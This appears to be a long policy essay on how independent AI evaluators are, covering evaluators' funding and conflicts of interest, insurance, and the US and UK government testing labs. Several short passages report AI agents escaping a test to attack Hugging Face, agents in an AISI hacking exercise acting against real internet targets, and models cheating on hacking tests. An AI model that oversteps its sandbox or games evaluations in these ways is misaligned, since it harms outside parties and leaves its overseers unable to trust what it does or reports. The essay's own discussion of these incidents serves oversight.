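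When the FSS closed, the government kept its archive open, and the archive later took in test results from a digital forensics firm that had shut down. Newer evidence went to 43 police forces and several private laboratories. Between October 2020 and September 2024, missing evidence was recorded as the reason more than 30,000 prosecutions, about 2% of the total, ended without a conviction. The category includes late expert reports, and without comparable figures from before 2012 nobody can say how much the closure contributed. The Lords committee has asked for a single national store independent of the police. A public archive for AI could hold every evaluator's test sets and results. It would need strict security, because developers could use a leaked test set to train their models to pass.

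Archives are of limited use without people who can interpret them. Tully warned in 2018 that laboratories could not keep making forensic scientists redundant and expect them to stay in the field. A government that contracts out most AI testing should permanently employ some experienced testers and have them rerun a sample of the contractors' tests each year. They could then recognise a poor test and report it to ministers in writing.

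## Do evaluators favour the companies that pay them?

Cladding manufacturers paid BRE for its fire tests, and BRE was lenient with some of them. But BRE had also trained its staff badly, so we can't tell from this case how much of the leniency came from the fees. A study of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat provides clearer evidence, because researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors at some factories and kept the old arrangement at others.

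### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year, who visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator. The formal safeguards were strong. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile factory cost about $800, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

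Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. At 233 of them, chosen at random, they worked with the regulator to make four changes in 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, about $900 in the first year, whatever the report said.
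3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

The colleges also took repeat readings at plants that still hired their own auditors. For airborne particles, these auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The four changes cut that share to about 5%.

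Better auditors joining the experiment can't explain the improvement. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new rules.

Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than at the other plants. Part of this difference comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties for small violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70%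 of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. More honest audits therefore reduced pollution mainly where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

Duflo and colleagues made the changes together, so the experiment can't show which ones mattered. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. But every assigned auditor became eligible at the same time. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a lenient auditor would win more business. If nobody repeated the readings, an assigned auditor could take the higher fee and make up the numbers.

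The effect may be smaller in AI evaluation. Many of Gujarat's auditors were inventing figures, and a second team could catch them by measuring the same pollutants in the same place. An AI evaluator is more likely to please a developer by omitting an awkward test or wording a finding gently. A second team could rerun every test in the report without discovering that one had been omitted.

### Bond ratings and Boeing

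A credit rating is harder to check than a pollution reading, because a bond may take years to default. Moody's began charging companies to rate their bonds in 1970, while Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974, when it made the same change. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's before the switch, but its ratings then rose to match.

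Jiang and colleagues estimate that S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, enough to save an issuer $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in the bond market would not explain that pattern.

But the higher ratings may have been more informative. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting default than agencies paid by investors. Both studies could be right if issuers shared more information with an agency they were paying, and the agency became more anxious to please them. AI evaluators have a similar problem, because they need information from the developer they might offend.

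Charging investors instead of the rated companies can still leave a conflict of interest, because investors have their own preferences about ratings. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research suggesting that an agency paid by investors may lean towards the ratings its clients want, although scrutiny from the rated company's investors can limit this.

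The conflict can be even stronger when the checkers are the company's own employees. The US Federal Aviation Administration had authorised Boeing employees to do much of its certification work before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that some of these employees had not passed on important safety information. A commentary in Fortune contrasts AI developers with Boeing, which could not decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem was ready to fly. The agency had kept the final decision, but it did not have all the facts that the Boeing employees acting for it had.

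### How AI evaluators get their money and access

METR has never accepted money from AI companies. Most of its income comes from donations. It lists foundations, individuals and UK AISI among its supporters, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once said it was open to donations from individual employees of AI labs, within limits, but METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier developers.

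However, the developers give METR free computing, which it describes as "significant free tokens" and uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all provided tokens and access. METR (2026) says it sometimes receives unreleased models and proprietary information, which it protects with six levels of confidentiality.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people, is one of the four groups assessing OpenAI from the inside. In September 2025 it published joint research with OpenAI on training models not to pursue hidden goals. Apollo knows the subject well, but if the assessment covered that training method, Apollo would be judging its own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about evaluators who helped design the controls they review. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit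 from stricter rules on who may do them, but financial auditors have long faced similar restrictions.

Goodfire, a commercial company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is another of the four groups. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that OpenAI's rival Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, it could gain from harsh findings about OpenAI, although the public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The evaluators' own standard would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not rule out the work. The rules for American heart-disease guidelines are stricter, because panel members with ties to a competing drug company may join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

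Evaluators can also become dependent on donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a single grant of $22.7 million to the non-profit from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support evaluators, and asks how the public would react if oil companies were in the same position. The comparison is a good reason to disclose funding, but shared funders are not evidence of biased findings. A donor who fears an AI catastrophe might even prefer alarming results.

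### How free access can bias an evaluator

Barnes has said METR is "not immune from conflicting incentives", citing free model access as an example. Suppose access is worth $2 million a year to an evaluator, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing it by 20 percentage points. The report would then cost the evaluator $400,000 in expectation, the same as if it put a $2 million contract at the same risk. Losing access could be worse than losing a contract, because an evaluator can look for another client but can't get an unreleased model from anyone else.

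Nobody has measured whether evaluators' concern about being invited back has softened any AI evaluation. Such an effect would be hard to detect, because it could occur without the developer making a threat.

Jobs at AI companies create a similar incentive. Bak-Coleman, citing METR's disclosures, reports that one evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time. The question in the evaluators' standard covers only whether staff work for the developer at the same time, so the answer on the form was "No". The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. A similar rule for AI evaluators would cover recent employment, and evaluators could add a question about job discussions.

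Family ties are harder to avoid in such a small field. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials also told Axios that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. A ban on everyone with past or personal ties would indeed exclude many of the most capable testers. Keeping people with current ties off the relevant assessment would exclude far fewer of them.

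Evaluators have proposed rules of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that frontier developers should not own, govern or have other significant business with the organisations that assess them. It also says that evaluators should refuse any payment or reward that depends on their findings. That would rule out a bonus for a favourable report, but it would be hard to apply when an evaluator privately hopes that such a report will bring future access. A legal right of access, like the one the FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers, would make it harder for a developer to use access as a reward.

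### Who else could pay or choose?

In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly. Under several proposals for AI, companies would not hire their auditors directly.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hiring | The developer | The developer | The developer drops a strict evaluator |
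| Pooled fund | Developers together | The fund | A large contributor threatens to leave |
| Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | Careless developers stay out |
| Random assignment | A fund or a clearinghouse | Chance, from an approved list | Too few evaluators are qualified |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer, through premiums | Normally the insurer | The damage exceeds what the insurer can pay |

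*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each leading developer pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. For companies investing $19 billion to $100 billion, that is roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and rotate them after a set period.

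The pool in Gujarat only partly supports this plan, because its money came from funds raised for the study, not from the plants. A voluntary fund with five equal contributors would lose a fifth of its income if one left, so even an independent manager would have reason to avoid upsetting them. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but the developers would still control access to their models unless the law gave assessors a right to it.

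The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each audit. Accreditation would help buyers who can't tell a good evaluator from a bad one. But joining and paying the fees would be voluntary, and developers might stay out, especially those with the most to hide. Governments could encourage developers to join by buying AI only from participants. The federation also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of politicians, and a federal clearinghouse could come under political pressure too.

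Random assignment works best with a long list of evaluators. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked at the Gujarat plants. The AI Evaluator Forum has 12 member organisations, and they don't all test for the same dangers. Suppose four evaluators can judge whether a model would help someone attack a power grid, and two have ties to its developer. That leaves two to choose from, and the threat to remove a poor one from the list is weak because only one would remain.

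Assigning a new evaluator for every model would also waste time, since each would have to learn the developer's systems and pass its security checks. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. An AI evaluator could stay with one developer for two or three years, which would save effort but give the two time to form closer ties. A second evaluator could do some of the work as a check on the first, if the field had enough qualified people.

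### Could insurers do the checking?

LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to verifiers that developers choose and pay. An insurer that overlooks a danger may have to pay for the harm, so it has a financial reason to look carefully. Another LawAI article gives the example of car insurers, which have offered safety training and monitored driving because fewer accidents mean fewer claims and allow lower premiums.

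AI insurers have few past losses to study, whereas car insurers can learn from millions of accidents. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* finds that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist, so they can't price the risk properly. It also says that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. This evidence mostly concerns businesses that use AI. An insurer covering one of the few frontier developers could demand access as a condition of the policy, but it would then need the same scarce experts as everyone else.

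The largest losses are a more serious problem, because an insurer has little reason to prevent damage it will never pay for. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but an insurer whose liability is capped at $20 billion expects to pay only $20 million. A test that halved the risk would reduce the expected damage by $500 million a year and the insurer's expected payout by $10 million. If the test cost $50 million, the insurer would not pay for it.

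Governments can cover larger losses than private insurers can. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory state scheme that charges developers risk-based fees, with no private insurer in between, but acknowledges that no government could pay for a disaster that threatened human existence. The state would also need good evaluators, because it would have to estimate the risk before setting the fee.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose money if a specified disaster happens. Developers would pay less interest if an independent index, similar to a credit rating, rated them as safer. If developers paid to be included in the index, its provider would have the same conflict of interest as S&P did after 1974.

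Insurance therefore suits frequent, limited harms better than catastrophes. Compulsory insurance could pay for ordinary data breaches and software failures, and insurers would gradually learn which precautions reduce claims. Evaluators need another reason to be strict about dangers that could bankrupt the insurer.

### Reputation, licensing and liability

Supporters of private evaluation reply that reputation is an evaluator's main asset, because a firm that passed a dangerous model could lose all its clients. Duflo and colleagues partly agree. They cite evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more, and they think reputation gives better incentives in markets with few auditors. Frontier AI has few evaluators and intense press attention, so reputation should matter more there than it did among Gujarat's textile plants.

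Still, a valuable reputation did not make Arthur Andersen a strict auditor of the American energy company Enron. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud before the company collapsed. The partners dealing with a client may care more about keeping it this year than about the firm's reputation in ten years. Developers may also prefer evaluators with a reputation for being easy to work with.

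Licensing raises the penalty for misconduct, because an evaluator that loses its licence can't work for anyone. Gujarat already licensed its auditors, but the regulator rarely checked their work. To work better than Gujarat's, a licensing scheme for AI evaluators would need regular inspections. It would also need rules on what evaluations must cover, since an honest evaluator can produce a misleadingly favourable report if the client leaves the main risks out of the assignment. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives an example from New York City, whose compulsory audits of AI hiring tools appear to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

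Liability would make careless evaluators pay for some of the harm they fail to prevent. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, based on interviews with people in the business, reports that it is still largely unclear who would be liable if a system passed an evaluation and later caused harm. Open-ended liability could drive away the few qualified firms. A law could instead hold evaluators liable for negligence up to a fixed sum and require them to insure against it. That would discourage sloppy work, but a small non-profit could not compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

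Patrick Sullivan, who works for a compliance firm, told Fathom that people will always suspect bias in a "pay-for-play business". He wants accreditors to check the evaluators. The Gujarat experiment is a model for these checks. If a developer's evaluations cost $10 million a year, repeating a random fifth of them would cost roughly $2 million. Whoever repeats them should work for neither the developer nor the original evaluator, and should have some time to try tests that aren't in the report.

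## Can a government evaluator stay independent and capable?

A government lab doesn't need fees from AI developers, so it avoids the main conflict of interest in evaluations that companies pay for. But politicians control its budget, choose its director and can tell it what to publish. The United States and Britain each set up a government evaluation lab in 2023, and the two have fared very differently.

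### The American centre, 2023 to 2026

The US AI Safety Institute began under President Biden, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It could not require any developer to provide a model. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to provide major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements left out other frontier developers and did not make the testing transparent to the public.

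In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new centre "pro-innovation" and "pro-science", and NIST (2025) described it as industry's primary point of contact within the government for testing and research. The small office was still supposed to look for dangers in AI models, but according to *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute*, it also had to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, which meant defending the American companies whose models it tested.

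Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost his job as CAISI's new director in April 2026 after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed him, and attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. That explanation is plausible, because the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier that year for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", but no official has confirmed it. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced Burns. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation.

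On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. It gives NIST only a consulting role and does not mention CAISI.

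A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story and names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

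The halt was not complete, since CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July. But in an August letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna cited reports that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under the administration's AI Action Plan, CAISI was to publish such findings "as appropriate", so officials were free to withhold them.

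Fall left in July, after three months. In *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, Johnson reports that the Commerce Department confirmed his departure and said NIST's director would be acting head. The department gave no reason. Axios's sources said Fall had resigned. Khanna wrote in one part of his letter that Fall resigned and in another that the White House reportedly ousted him.

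By August the voluntary testing framework was ready. A White House official said agencies had met their deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The tests are classified, so outsiders can't judge how good they are.

The next month, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

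In October the news site The Information reported plans to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In the report, which Reuters summarises in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the move. A Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage the centre. If so, Commerce shared control willingly, at least at first.

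The Associated Press reported on 8 November that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two anonymous former officials. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. No published document sets out the arrangement, but two news organisations with different sources described similar changes, so the White House probably gained more direct control. Some critics fear that it could now alter or mute findings to please the industry, though neither report gives an example of this. Others told the Associated Press that the move could bring CAISSI more influence and money.

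### The security case for secrecy

The administration had serious reasons to restrict publication. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, officials worried that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. An attacker might learn from a detailed report which model to use and how to get results from it. Keeping tests secret also makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass them. And the NSA knows more about hacking than a standards agency does.

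Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, accepted much of this. In a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that the government should protect critical systems. But he asked them to let CAISI publish its research where possible, because outside researchers learn from it and because it had exposed security weaknesses in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models.

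Secrecy creates security risks of its own. The Congressional Research Service warns that putting sensitive details about many models into federal systems could attract attackers. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and judges whether a model meets it. The federation suggests that research centres with federal funding, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, make independent assessments before the agencies decide. The centres' agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. They would still depend on the Defense Department, which wants to use the models.

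The government could withhold the most dangerous details and publish the rest. It could report how often a model succeeded, under what conditions and with which safeguards, without describing the attack. Even a score alone might help criminals choose which model to steal, but it also helps hospitals and banks judge how quickly they need to improve their defences. UK AISI's reports are a good test of whether this compromise works.

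### What UK AISI has

UK AISI has almost six times the funding of its American counterpart, CAISI, according to Transformer, and about eight times according to the Associated Press. The estimates differ mainly because Transformer includes a temporary loan in CAISI's funding. Both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

| | CAISI, later CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $10m a year, plus a $10m loan spread over two years | £66m in 2025/26, then £60m a year to 2029/30 |
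| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than 100 technical staff |
| Parent | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Power to demand models | None | None |
| Public reports, second half of 2026 | Few after the reported instruction in June | Frequent |

AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of shared public computing resources, so it can run long tests without buying its own data centre. DSIT, its parent department, reports that the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and secured access agreements with the major frontier developers.

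More staff and computing seem to have produced more findings. Transformer notes that the developers' own safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported some privately, so the comparison doesn't show that it found nothing. Transformer also says that CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. (Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds AI evaluators.)

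UK AISI's legal position is no stronger. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes it as a directorate of its department. The institute has no regulatory powers and tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements that developers could end. If OpenAI stopped cooperating, the institute could test only the models OpenAI had released, with the public version's filters on.

But it publishes much more. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 19 posts between 8 June and 26 October 2026, a period that began just before the reported instruction to CAISI. They include evaluations of particular models, new testing tools and a report that models cheated in all of the institute's tests of hacking ability. Others announce partnerships, so the total overstates the amount of research.

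### The December 2026 test

On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that an earlier simulation, The Last Ones, represented a small, weakly defended company network. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI wanted to know whether a model could find one without human help.

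| OpenAI model | Result on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in 11 runs; a technical fault stopped the 12th |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives these figures and describes GPT-5.6 Sol as the control. The older model's failures showed that the network was not simply easy to break into. In April, only one model had finished The Last Ones, succeeding in three of its ten attempts.

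Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence about this network, because a model with a true success rate below about 78% would succeed twelve times in a row less than one time in twenty. The result is weaker evidence about other networks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The fastest run used about $50 of computing and took 5 hours and 18 minutes, long enough that a real company's defenders might have noticed the attack.

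The report was useful to defenders without giving criminals access to the unprotected model. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now. UK AISI had consulted the Centre when building its new simulations. An American agency could have published the same kind of result and left out the same details.

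### When the public tester causes the incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a serious failure of its own. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an AI agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. Investigators counted 19 such actions. They found no evidence of real-world harm, but in the worst case a human volunteer had to spot and reject malicious code.

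The institute had deliberately given the models open internet access and switched off the developers' filters. It had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. The behaviour began on 25 July. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the tests, so it went unnoticed until 28 July, when the security team saw unusual network traffic. The team stopped all the runs within about an hour.

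OpenAI's models had escaped from one of the company's own tests and attacked Hugging Face the same month, so public ownership neither caused nor prevented this kind of failure. UK AISI publicly described its mistakes and later published two follow-ups, one on security changes and another on why the main model had behaved as it did. It also planned an independent review by METR. But METR lists UK AISI among its supporters, so the institute would be choosing a reviewer it helps to fund. Britain's National Audit Office or a parliamentary committee could choose the reviewer instead.

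### Pay and yearly budgets

A government lab competes for staff with the companies it tests. Suppose a lab has 30 testers, a third leave each year for better pay, and each replacement takes six months to become useful. Even if the lab fills every vacancy immediately, it loses five testers' worth of work each year, or a sixth of its capacity. Raising each tester's pay by $200,000 would cost $6 million. That is 60% of CAISSI's regular budget but only 6% of the $100 million that a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise.

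Public service attracts some experts despite the lower pay. Burns left Anthropic for CAISI, and UK AISI has recruited from leading AI companies. But Burns's dismissal gave others in the industry a reason not to follow him. A researcher might take a large pay cut for an important job, but is less likely to do so if a politician can fire them within a week because of where they used to work.

CAISI's funding is also uncertain from year to year. Transformer put the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, a third of it from the loan. Once the loan is spent, the centre will have to shrink unless Congress replaces the money. In June, members of the House science committee wanted to authorise more funding but could not go above a $20 million ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee.

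UK AISI can plan further ahead because DSIT has allocated it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. That is less than the £66 million for 2025/26, and it does not rise with inflation. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26, a real cut of 16%. Newer models also need longer tests and more computing, so a stable budget may still be too small.

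### Moving between government and industry

The best evaluators often come from AI companies, and some go back. Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment at OpenAI, was CAISI's head of AI safety when Transformer wrote about the center in July. He later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An official who hopes to work for a developer might avoid offending it, though nobody has shown that such a move changed a test result.

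A public lab could keep new recruits away from their former employer's models for a year or two, and require senior staff to wait before joining a company whose models they have tested. Waiting periods deter recruits, so the government might have to pay people while they wait.

UK AISI has close ties to industry and to ministers. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Leung's second job probably helps the institute's findings reach decision-makers, but it also means one of the institute's leaders works for a politician whom those findings could embarrass.

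### A state that buys and promotes AI

Governments also want to use the models they test. Three days after Executive Order 14409, Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". A harsh test result could delay a tool the military wants. But the military would suffer if a model failed during an operation, and the same memorandum requires adopted systems to be reliable and controllable. A government buyer therefore has good reason to test for failures that would hurt it, but less reason to test for harm to everyone else.

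Purchasing disputes can also bias evaluation against a developer. After the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon, a harsh government report on an Anthropic model could look like punishment even if it were fair. Giving every developer the same tests and publishing the results would make such suspicions easier to check.

In 2026, the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. According to Transformer, Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's technical capabilities, and CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but the tests seem to have had little influence on the outcome. Senior White House and Treasury officials, business leaders and a former AI adviser argued over the decision. The administration may have been right to act, but it could have reached the same decision without an evaluation lab.

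Promoting the national industry creates a related conflict. The Commerce Department's mission is economic growth, and in 2025 CIO Dive quoted Lutnick as saying that innovators "will no longer be limited" by what he called censorship and regulations. In Britain, UK AISI's parent department also promotes industry. Think Digital Partners' *DSIT spending plans put digital government and AI at heart of reform* (2026) describes the department as responsible both for growing the technology economy and for digital services across government. It received up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, more than twice what UK AISI will receive over four years.

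Most of the models UK AISI has tested so far come from American companies, and a bad result for OpenAI does British ministers little harm. The institute would find it harder to stay independent if it found a serious danger in a model from a British company that its own department had funded.

### Which protections would have helped?

Five common proposals would give a public evaluator more independence. Britain has adopted one of them, and the United States has adopted none for CAISI.

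| Protection | CAISSI | UK AISI | Likely effect on events in Washington in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mandate in law | No | No | Would have secured its role in testing, but not its influence |
| A fixed term for the director | No | No | Might have kept Burns in office, if the law also limited dismissal |
| A duty to publish | No | No | Would have blocked a general halt to publication |
| Multi-year funding | No | Planned to 2029/30 | Would have helped with hiring, but not with political pressure |
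| Distance from ministers | No | No | Could have prevented informal reporting to the White House |

A mandate in law would make it harder to close an evaluator or quietly give its work to someone else. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before Congress, would write CAISI's existing work into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State. Energy has supercomputers and national security expertise, and the move would take CAISI out of a department whose mission is growth. But each of these departments has its own uses for AI, so moving CAISI would replace one conflict of interest with another.

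A president can ignore an evaluator even if the law protects it. Congress could require officials to obtain CAISSI's assessment before restricting a model on safety grounds, and to explain in writing if they reject it. In an emergency, they could act first and explain within a few days. This requirement would have shown whether the decision on Anthropic's model followed the evidence, without giving CAISI the final say.

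A fixed five-year term would not have protected Burns if the president could still dismiss him at will, and recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for Congress to protect agency heads from dismissal. A requirement to give Congress written reasons for a dismissal would be easier to defend in court and would make political dismissals more embarrassing. Neither rule would have kept Fall in his job if he resigned voluntarily, but the law could shorten the vacancy after a resignation, for example by requiring a career scientist to serve as deputy and take over automatically.

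Of the five, a duty to publish would have made the most difference in 2026. It should set a deadline, such as 60 days after a test, and cover at least the model's name, what the evaluators measured, the test conditions and the main result. The words "as appropriate" in the AI Action Plan show why officials should not be able to decide case by case whether the duty applies. They could still classify dangerous details, but an independent auditor with security clearance should review what they withhold and report how many results remain secret. Britain needs this protection too, because its government kept the results of the 2001 cladding test confidential for years before the Grenfell fire.

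An evaluator that keeps its distance from ministers loses some influence, and one that never spoke to them might be ignored. UK AISI benefits from working with the National Cyber Security Centre and from having an adviser to the prime minister among its leaders. The law could let ministers set broad priorities, receive results early and respond to them, but forbid them to change a finding or stop a test without a written instruction. The evaluator would have to publish that instruction, after a delay if security required it. Under such a law, CAISI's staff could have advised the White House without taking unrecorded orders from it.

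UK AISI's freedom to publish depends on its ministers, who don't need a vote in Parliament to restrict it. They could halt its reports at any time, as officials reportedly did in Washington. Protections are easier to pass while an evaluator and its government are on good terms, because ministers who have just been embarrassed by a report have little reason to give up control over the next one.

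## Which evaluation work should go to whom?

Evaluating a frontier model involves several different jobs, so a government can divide the work between public evaluators, which ministers can silence, and private ones, which developers can drop. Some jobs require inspecting a model's internal workings and produce results that would help a terrorist. Others are routine checks that many firms could do. Two research papers have proposed ways to divide these jobs, and their proposals differ mainly on who should run the most sensitive tests.

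### What nine other industries do

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes. Eight are American and cover civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial products, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. The ninth is the EU's system for auditing large online platforms. For each regime, the paper estimates how "critical" the audits are, based on four measures, and how much of the auditing a public body does itself.

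| Part of criticality | What it captures | How the study measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk uncertainty | How poorly people understand the risks | Length of international standards, and the share still in development |
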